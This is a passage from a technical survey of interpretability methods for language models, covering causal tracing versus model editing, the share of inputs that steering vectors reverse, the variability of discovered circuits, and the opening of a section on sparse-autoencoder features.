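(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

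At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores was explained by the edited layer, the tracing effect, or both.

| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
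| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the researchers knew the layer, the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points.

Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer, rather than a large advantage for layer 6. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except 28. Scores at layer 6 were also so high that little variation remained for tracing to predict.

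A harder test suggests that the high scores don't explain the result. Hase and colleagues also checked whether each new answer carried over to rewordings of the prompt. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in scores on this test, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 30.3%.

They also looked for conditions in which tracing might do better:

- *Concentrated facts.* For 74 of the facts, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers. Adding it raised the explained variance in rewrite scores from 92.7% to 92.9%.
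- *Other kinds of edit.* The researchers tried erasing facts and strengthening them, with four editing methods. Tracing added at most 3.2 points, and this was for an artificial task in which the model had to give the correct answer despite a noised subject.
- *Other set-ups.* The conclusion also held for a second model, GPT2-XL, a second dataset, and a version of tracing that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

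Layer 6 remains a good default for editing GPT-J because edits made there have succeeded on average. Hase and colleagues credit averaged tracing with identifying the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But tracing a particular fact to layer 17 is not a good reason to edit it there.

Layers with high average tracing effects can also have high average editing success, just as states with more immigrants had less illiteracy in Robinson's census figures. These correlations between group averages don't have to hold among individual facts or people.

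### Why edits work in other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, because a model builds up information gradually from layer to layer. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, since swapping a model's layers usually does great damage, and they leave the idea for others to test.

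They also argue that tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights would best alter the model's answer. On this view, the tracing results can be correct and still be a poor guide to editing.

Later studies have found closer agreement in some models. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), editing worked better at layers and word positions with higher average tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing effect and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream.

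These correlations compare layer averages, so they don't contradict the result for single facts. They show that averaged tracing can help choose a default layer in some models, but an engineer still has to test edits in a new model to find out whether it helps there.

Even a single fact may be too large a unit, because each tracing result describes one prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with a prompt beginning "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layers 12 and 20 with two other wordings. These few examples don't show how often the layer changes with the wording.

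Choosing layers separately for each input has had mixed results. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared this with using layers selected by causal tracing. The score for successful edits rose from 95.2 to 96.0, but the score for carrying edits over to related inputs fell from 93.3 to 91.1. Barez and colleagues now describe localisation as a useful starting point but insufficient on its own, because a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

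### How to build and apply a steering vector

A steering vector is the same for every prompt, and it is itself an average.

The method in most of the studies below is *contrastive activation addition*. One of its standard datasets tests whether a model prefers small immediate rewards, with questions such as whether it would like (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. To build a vector for this preference, a researcher does the following:

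1. Add the answer that shows the behaviour, here B, to the end of the question. Run the model and save the activation at that answer, a(x, y⁺).
2. Do the same with the other answer to get a(x, y⁻).
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)].

To steer the model on a new question, the researcher adds λv to the activation at the same layer, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ should push the model away from the behaviour.

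Researchers usually measure the success of steering using *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. For each question, they take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, subtract the logit of the other answer, and calculate how much steering changes this difference. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the first answer relative to the second by about 2.7.

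This gives a separate effect for every question. If the effect is negative, the vector has moved the model away from the intended behaviour, and the input is called *reversed* or, in some papers, "anti-steerable".

### A positive average with 30% of inputs reversed

Suppose a steering vector adds 2 to the logit difference on 70 inputs and subtracts 1 on the other 30. The average effect is

(70 × 2 + 30 × (−1)) / 100 = 1.1.

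A paper that reported only the average effect of 1.1 would make the vector look successful, although it moved 30% of the inputs the wrong way and moved none of them by 1.1. A vector that added 1.1 to every input could produce the same average, and so could one that added 3 to half of them and subtracted 0.8 from the rest.

A confidence interval for the average doesn't show that the effect is reversed on some inputs either. Here the 95% interval is about 0.8 to 1.4, which is entirely above zero. It shows how precisely the researcher has estimated the average, not how much the effect varies between inputs. With 10,000 inputs in the same proportions, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but the effect would still be reversed on 30% of them.

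The model's answer doesn't always change on a reversed input. Subtracting 1 from the logit difference multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 0.37. Odds of 10 to 1 fall to 3.7 to 1, which leaves the intended answer more likely, while odds of 2 to 1 fall to 0.74 to 1, which makes the other answer more likely. The share of reversed inputs and the share of changed answers are therefore separate results.

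### How many inputs move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this variation input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and its attitudes to risk and power. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b.

For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the resulting logit differences. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The questions about immediate rewards fell into two separate clusters, and their average described neither cluster well.

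Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make the vectors more reliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of these datasets. They tried seven types of prompt, with different combinations of instructions, worked examples and prefilled answers. For each dataset and prompt type, they built a vector from 250 questions and tested it at strength 1 on 500 others.

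All seven prompt types had a positive average effect over the 36 datasets, and none was clearly better than the rest. The share of reversed inputs was:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Inputs reversed |
|---|---|
| All datasets, by prompt type | 29–43% |
| Single datasets | 3–50% |
| Six most steerable datasets | 9.5–22.5% |
| Six least steerable datasets | About half |

The range of 29–43% covers seven ways of building the vectors. The share for a single dataset can be as low as 3% or as high as 50%, so the range does not predict the result for any one behaviour. All of these questions have two fixed answers, and in open-ended writing a vector can fail in other ways, for example by making the text incoherent.

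### What predicts a reversal

Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect on a question depended partly on how the answers were labelled, which had little to do with the behaviour. In some datasets, the vector worked better when the intended answer was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. Whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No" made a similar difference. The researchers had balanced the labels in the training data, so an uneven mix did not cause these differences. The labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

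In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, published online in 2026), Braun looked for causes in the activations used to build each vector. The thesis covers the same model and datasets as the earlier paper, so it extends those results without independently confirming them. Braun found two predictors.

*Directional agreement* measures how closely the difference for each training question matches the direction of the final vector. Braun uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversed inputs.

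A little algebra shows why agreement can be poor even when the average looks good. Write δᵢ for the difference from question i, so that v is the average of the δᵢ. Then

(1/N) Σ δᵢ · v = v · v = |v|²,

which is positive for any vector other than zero. On average, the training differences therefore always point the vector's way, however many of them point against it. If 70 differences are +2 along some line and 30 are −1, the vector is +1.1 along that line, and 30 questions point the opposite way.

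*Separability* measures how far apart the activations for the two kinds of answer are along the vector:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the two groups and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. When the groups overlap heavily, d′ is small, and Braun found more reversed inputs.

More training questions of the same kind are unlikely to help. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

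Researchers can calculate both predictors before they steer anything, so they can rule out unpromising behaviours with little effort. But the predictors only estimate the share of reversed inputs in a dataset, not which inputs will be reversed. In Braun's comparison of the seven prompt types, many pairs of types had correlations above 0.8 across datasets, so they largely agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer. Across single questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Whether an input is reversed therefore depends on the particular vector as well as on the input.

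The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers and counts how often this already gives the right next word. Across 24 families of concepts and five models, the highest count over all layers correlated at 0.86–0.91 with the largest steering effect. In one demonstration, steering from "London" to "Paris" worked at the layer this method selected but had no effect at the middle layer, a common default. The method predicts steering effects for concepts and layers, again not for single prompts.

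In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict the outcome of individual steering attempts. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models with 1.7–3 billion parameters, using 150 target concepts such as emojis or a formal tone. A language model judged whether each response lacked the concept, included it coherently, or was incoherent. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict this verdict by comparing the activations at the first few tokens with what they would have been without steering.

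The classifier scored about 0.7 on macro-F1 for concepts absent from its training. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three outcomes equal weight. This score is good enough to save time when searching for a suitable strength, but a large share of the predictions are still wrong. Fan and colleagues also had no category for reversal, so a response that moved away from the concept would count as merely lacking it.

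### Newer methods and larger models

If one direction doesn't suit every input, researchers can adapt the intervention to each input. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, choose the steering strength separately for each prompt. Their method compares the prompt's concept with the steering vector, uses the similarity to sample several candidate strengths, and tests how each one changes the logits. On four Llama models with 1–8 billion parameters, it scored 7 to 38 points higher than fixed steering.

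The method improved the logit difference on just over 77% of prompts. The remaining prompts, nearly a quarter, can include some where the logit difference hardly changed as well as some where the effect reversed, so their share isn't directly comparable with the 29–43% that Braun and colleagues report.

Other methods adapt the direction to each input. *IDEEA* (2026) clusters the training activations and picks the direction that best matches each new input. *Learning to Steer* (2025), which steers models that handle both images and text, trains a small model to predict a separate vector for each input. Both address the cause that Braun identified. But a higher average score could come from larger gains on inputs that already moved the right way, so finding out whether fewer inputs move the wrong way requires measuring the effect on each one.

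Studies of how steering varies with model size use several units of analysis. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be easy in the 14-billion one too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Billa counted steerable concepts in Pythia models. The count rose from 5 out of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, but levelled off after 2.8 billion.

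*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested whether individual dictionary features could produce a specified effect within a limited range of strengths. At layer 20, 12 of 100 features failed in a 2-billion-parameter model and 2 of 75 failed in a 9-billion-parameter model. But at layer 36 of the larger model, 46 of 100 failed.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), the widest comparison, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5–70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse, which gives little reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem. These results are for whole models, and a model with no average improvement may still have improved on many inputs and got worse on many others. We therefore don't know whether the share of reversed inputs falls in larger models.

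### What to report beside the average

The most useful addition is a plot of the effects on all the inputs, which would show two clusters or a long tail at once. Where there is only room for numbers, three are enough to reconstruct the average:

average = (1 − r)g − rl,

where r is the share of reversed inputs, g is the average gain on the others, and l is the average loss on the reversed ones. For the vector in the example, r is 30%, g is 2 and l is 1. The average can't be turned back into these three numbers, so a reader who has only the 1.1 can't recover them.

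The share of reversed inputs needs its own margin of error. With 500 test inputs, a share of 30% has a margin of about 4 percentage points. If none of the 500 is reversed, the true share could still be as high as 0.6%. These margins apply only to inputs like the ones tested, so an auditor who steers a model to make it less aware of being tested needs to measure the share on the audit's own prompts.

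Researchers should also report what distinguishes the reversed inputs, starting with simple properties such as the label or position of the intended answer. If they search enough properties, they will find one that fits by chance, so they should test any that seems predictive on new inputs. For causal tracing, the equivalent is to report the correlation across facts within each layer alongside that layer's average.

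To support a claim about one input, a researcher has to measure the effect on that input. If the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, this takes one run with the vector and one without. If the model writes a free response, the researcher has to repeat both runs several times, because the response can vary from run to run.

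## Circuits: one diagram for a task or one for each prompt

To explain a whole behaviour, researchers combine thousands of patching measurements into a circuit, which they draw as a diagram. Most papers give one circuit per task, although a model may handle some of the task's prompts differently from others.

The standard example is *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the circuit's supposed algorithm in three steps: find the names, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

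### From many prompts to one circuit

The components in these diagrams are MLPs and *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. A connection links a component to a later component that reads its output. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way to choose among the connections:

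1. Write a set of prompts for the task, and pair each with a corrupted prompt that has a different answer. In the example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.
2. Score every connection on every prompt. The score s(e; x) of connection e on prompt x measures how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes when that connection carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. Most software estimates this from gradients, because testing each connection separately takes too long.
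3. Average each connection's scores over the N prompts: s(e) = (1/N) Σ s(e; xᵢ).
4. Rank the connections by their averages, and keep the smallest top group that reaches a target faithfulness on new prompts, usually at least 80%.

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)].

Here m is the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit's connections intact, and ∅ is the model with every connection corrupted. If m is 4 for G, 2.4 for C and −4 for ∅, the faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8. Faithfulness is above 1 if m is higher for C than for G, and below 0 if m is lower for C than for ∅.

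Step 3 averages each connection's scores across prompts, which replaces a set of scores for each prompt with one set for the whole task. Suppose a model uses connection A on half of the prompts and connection B on the other half, and each scores 1 when the model uses it and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.5, so both rank above a connection that scores 0.4 on every prompt. The finished diagram shows A and B as parts of one mechanism, though the model never uses them together. A connection that scores 1 on only 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.05 and is probably left out of the diagram, even if the model depends on it completely for those prompts.

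### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested the effect of averaging by mixing two tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". In the other, the model read which object was in which box, then had to name the object in one of the boxes. They found three circuits in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each made of the top 5% of connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
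|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. But the mixed circuit scores at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It does this by combining them. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who had mistaken the mixture for a single task would have seen nothing wrong in the faithfulness scores.

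### Variants of a single task

Even prompts for a single task can differ in how the model handles them. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks by, for example, changing the number of people in the sentence, switching from active to passive, or replacing names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. A circuit *transfers* if it is about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit.

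| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. That total mostly reflects the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so the table shows how often circuits fell short but not by how much. Some shortfalls were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

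Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

To keep such mechanisms apart, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging. They record which connections matter most on each prompt, cluster prompts whose most important connections are similar, and find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way. A similar approach, clustering heatmaps, revealed the copyright tag on horse photographs.

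Clustering separated different tasks perfectly. It also put the two variants into different clusters in all seven pairs without transfer. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of those pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Circuits from randomly grouped prompts divided this way in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

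Choosing the number of clusters is also difficult. An automatic rule divided a mixture of two tasks into seven clusters. In the tests on variants, the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written, which someone studying a new task couldn't do.

### A circuit for each prompt

Grouping still gives many prompts the same circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) instead looks for a circuit for each prompt, because a task circuit doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. Small circuits recovered much of the model's performance on single questions from the indirect object task, arithmetic and two multiple-choice benchmarks.

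Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without corrupted prompts or averaging. They start from the components that directly raise the score of the right answer and work backwards. Whenever an attention head reads from a particular word, they look for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would stop it from doing so, then trace those signals to the components that produced them.

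They applied this to indirect object prompts with 15 wordings and two orders of the names. The answer, Mary, is the first name in the running example and the second in the other order, which begins "When John and Mary went to the store". The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clusters, one for each order, and the wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller clusters, grouped by wording. So we can't assume that what changes the circuit in one model also changes it in another.

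The two clusters in GPT-2 small share an important component, head 9 of layer 9 (counting both from 0), which copies a name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". This signal can't identify an answer that comes first, so the head then relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A diagram of components alone would show the same head in both circuits but not the different signals. A language model wrote the labels, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive, not conclusive. They also traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuits don't explain its mistakes.

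In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a similar effect of sentence templates using another method. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject, as in "The book on the table". The circuits fell into two groups according to template, overlapping heavily within each group and hardly at all between groups. They also found separate circuits for different templates on other tasks and in a second model.

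Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one case, they took a circuit from one prompt and patched it on another. The circuit should have encouraged plural verbs, but it encouraged singular verbs instead.

Faithfulness becomes hard to interpret on a single prompt because its denominator, the difference that the corruption makes to the full model, can be close to zero. Suppose that difference is 8 on one prompt and the circuit reproduces 7 of it, for a faithfulness of 0.875. On another prompt, the model's difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.5. The faithfulness is then 5, far from the ideal of 1, even though the circuit is closer to the model than before (0.4 away instead of 1). In one case, the distance from a perfect score grew from 0.27 to about 80 as Wu and colleagues added connections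 to a circuit that had 31. They argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless effects of the division. *Query Circuits* proposes a different measure for single prompts. Reporting the undivided gap as well would make the problem visible.

### Do prompts share a circuit, and does it belong to the task?

Finding a circuit for each prompt also makes it possible to check how well a task circuit represents its prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit was the top 10% of the model's parts, and the task's circuit was every part that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They measured two properties:

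- *Consistency* is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- *Specificity* is how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's circuit.

They repeated this at two levels of detail, once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts, and once with each of the hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons as a part.

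| Main scoring method | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were much the same from prompt to prompt, but also from task to task. Removing the circuit for one task damaged the others about as much as removing their own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, which probably do work that the model needs for almost anything. A diagram labelled "addition circuit" may therefore contain little that is special to addition. (Addition did have some special parts. Removing the components that set its circuit apart cost 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.)

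Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. They were usually specific to their task, but the neurons shared by half of the prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. A neuron circuit for the whole task can help to show which neurons matter for that task, but it describes what happens on one prompt very poorly. Circuits of dictionary features behaved much like neuron circuits in the one model tested.

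High consistency among heads and MLPs is compatible with the clusters that Franco and colleagues found. The model used the same head on their two kinds of prompt but with different inputs, and a list of components doesn't show that difference.

### Seventy-five circuits for one computation

Two circuits can also look different when the model is doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers used four lists of words, from rare to very common, and a fifth that mixed them. In each model, they found a circuit for each list three times, with fresh prompts each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

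The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different lists and only 0.39 for circuits from the same list. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, so the low overlap between lists is little evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

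Next, the researchers tested whether the connections that set one list's circuit apart helped that list more than the others. They started with the connections that all five lists shared, added the ones from a single list, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the list the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other lists was 81–97% of the gain on the original list.

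Activation patching led to the same conclusion. When the researchers patched the activation at the last word of one prompt into another, the output of the four larger models followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts used words from the same list.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying the answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the average overlap between the two rules' circuits was 0.21, compared with 0.79 between circuits from repeated searches on the same rule.

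Makou and colleagues conclude that these models have a single copying mechanism, and that the search returns one of many circuits that can represent it. But they did not look for differences between word positions or inside a component, so they would have missed an effect like the one Franco and colleagues found, where one head receives different signals. Whole circuits also did not transfer equally well in both directions between rarer and more common words. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words had more connections.

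### Why transfer is a better test than overlap

Overlap between circuits can be low because models are redundant. Suppose two connections each carry all the information the model needs. Removing either one has no effect as long as the other remains. A search that removes connections one at a time, like the one Makou and colleagues used, drops whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Two searches that test the connections in different orders can therefore return circuits that have nothing in common but both work on every prompt.

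High overlap can be just as misleading. Nainani and colleagues added the words "Mary was happy" to the middle of the indirect object prompt. Both names now appear twice, so the three-step algorithm should remove both and fail. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary", though less strongly. The new circuits found for this prompt and for one with a third "Mary" included all of the original circuit's components and overlapped with its connections by 92% and 85%, respectively.

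But the original circuit did not behave like the model on these prompts. Its faithfulness was 1.29 on the first and 2.59 on the second, because it preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which cut every connection outside the circuit. This left some heads with input only from the second "John", so they always suppressed "John". In the full model, an important head divides its attention between the two names.

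For the variants that Rai and colleagues compared, the overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

A transfer test runs a circuit found on one set of prompts on another set, so it measures behaviour directly. If the addition circuit scores −0.17 on the box task, it leaves out something the box task requires. Nainani and colleagues' example shows that the test has to compare the circuit with the full model, because a circuit can give the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the model.

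A successful transfer test doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism, because the mixed circuit worked on both addition and boxes. This is why it matters that Makou and colleagues also looked at the added connections separately and swapped activations between prompts. A failed transfer may mean only that the circuit is too small for harder prompts.

### Do the results conflict?

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were and kept the structure of the prompt, while Rai and colleagues mostly changed the structure. The results agree where the studies are most similar. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs in Rai and colleagues' experiment transferred both ways.

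Results on verb agreement suggest the same. When Makou and colleagues varied only the frequency of the nouns, connections from one frequency group gave other groups 94–99% of the benefit. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap, but they were comparing different templates.

Makou and colleagues' result weakens any argument that rests only on overlap between circuits, which includes much of the evidence from Wu and colleagues. Running the circuits from each of Wu and colleagues' two template groups on the other group's prompts would show whether the model uses different mechanisms for the two groups. Franco and colleagues also sorted their circuits by overlap, but they have further evidence from the signals that reach the shared head.

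The hardest cases to interpret are the 86 pairs with transfer in only one direction. Makou and colleagues' largest model would probably count as one of these cases under Rai and colleagues' rule, yet Makou and colleagues found a single mechanism in their other tests. Some of the 86 pairs may likewise be variants of one mechanism that need more connections of the same kind. That explanation works less well for the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

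### How the analyst's choices change the claim

Circuits also depend on the method used to score components. When Li and Subramani compared two common scoring methods, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that their main method found for different tasks.

Faithfulness scores also depend on researchers' choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores can change greatly with seemingly minor details of how researchers disable the rest of the model. In the largest model Makou and colleagues studied, accuracy was low when they kept only the connections shared by all five word lists. It was 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, as many studies do.

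*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter to a company that wants to use a circuit in the technical documentation required by EU law. The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, identifying indirect objects. Mahale varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the way of disabling connections, the measure of success and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

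A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about the model. It stated whether the behaviour takes place mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale calculated how often two combinations of settings led to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that led to claim c.

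| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All settings vary | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Claim mentions only the layers | 57.3% |
| Claim mentions only the layers, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

The most common claim, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers. A company could have filed either claim and supported it with published methods.

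Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The circuits carry some information, since random circuits of the same sizes would have disagreed in 38% of pairs.

Using the same sample of prompts made almost no difference. Analysts often estimate uncertainty by repeating an analysis on new samples, which here would have made the claim look very stable and missed nearly all of the disagreement. This is compatible with Makou and colleagues' finding that new prompts change many of the connections, because a claim about early or late layers can still hold after many such changes. The samples all came from the same narrow task, so the result doesn't show that prompts are unimportant.

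The 73% weights every surviving combination equally, but many analysts would use the same default settings, so it doesn't estimate how often two real analysts would disagree. One measure of success also accounts for 52% of the surviving combinations, because almost no circuits failed it, while 63–78% failed each of the other three.

Makou and colleagues' work suggests the objection that different circuits may do the same thing. To test this, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence for different mechanisms than it seems, because the least accurate groups of circuits got only about half of the prompts right and may just be poor circuits. The most accurate were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few errors. Makou and colleagues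 compared circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

The objection doesn't help much for a regulatory filing, though. If circuits in the early and late layers can each reproduce the behaviour, a filing that places it in the early layers is still misleading.

Mahale proposes that anyone filing such a claim should list all the defensible settings, run the analysis with each, and file the claim only if a large enough share of them agree. The most lenient threshold in the study is 80%, and the most common claim reached 41%. A company could raise the share by leaving out settings that disagree, and Mahale's requirement of a citation for each listed setting doesn't prevent this. The settings could also agree and still be wrong, because most of them could share the same bias.

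## Sparse dictionary features: labels, firings and single outputs

Attention heads and MLPs do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit built from them can show where a calculation happens without showing what it is about. The dictionary features of a sparse autoencoder are much finer units, and each has a plain-language label, such as "deception and manipulation". A label is usually based on a dozen or so passages of text, but readers tend to use it to interpret every case where the feature fires or doesn't fire, and the output that followed.

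### How training produces a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The *encoder* takes an activation x and computes a firing strength for every dictionary feature:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Feature i has its own weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ, and it stays silent whenever wᵢ · x + bᵢ is zero or below. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its firing strength, plus a constant c:

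x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large body of text:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|.

The second part is the *sparsity term*. A larger λ gives it more weight, which leads to fewer firings and larger errors. Some newer versions drop this term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest firings.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so roughly 12 million fired at least once.

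The loss has no term for whether a feature matches a human concept or fires on all the texts where that concept appears. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce such features anyway, and they have to check whether it did.

### How a feature gets its label

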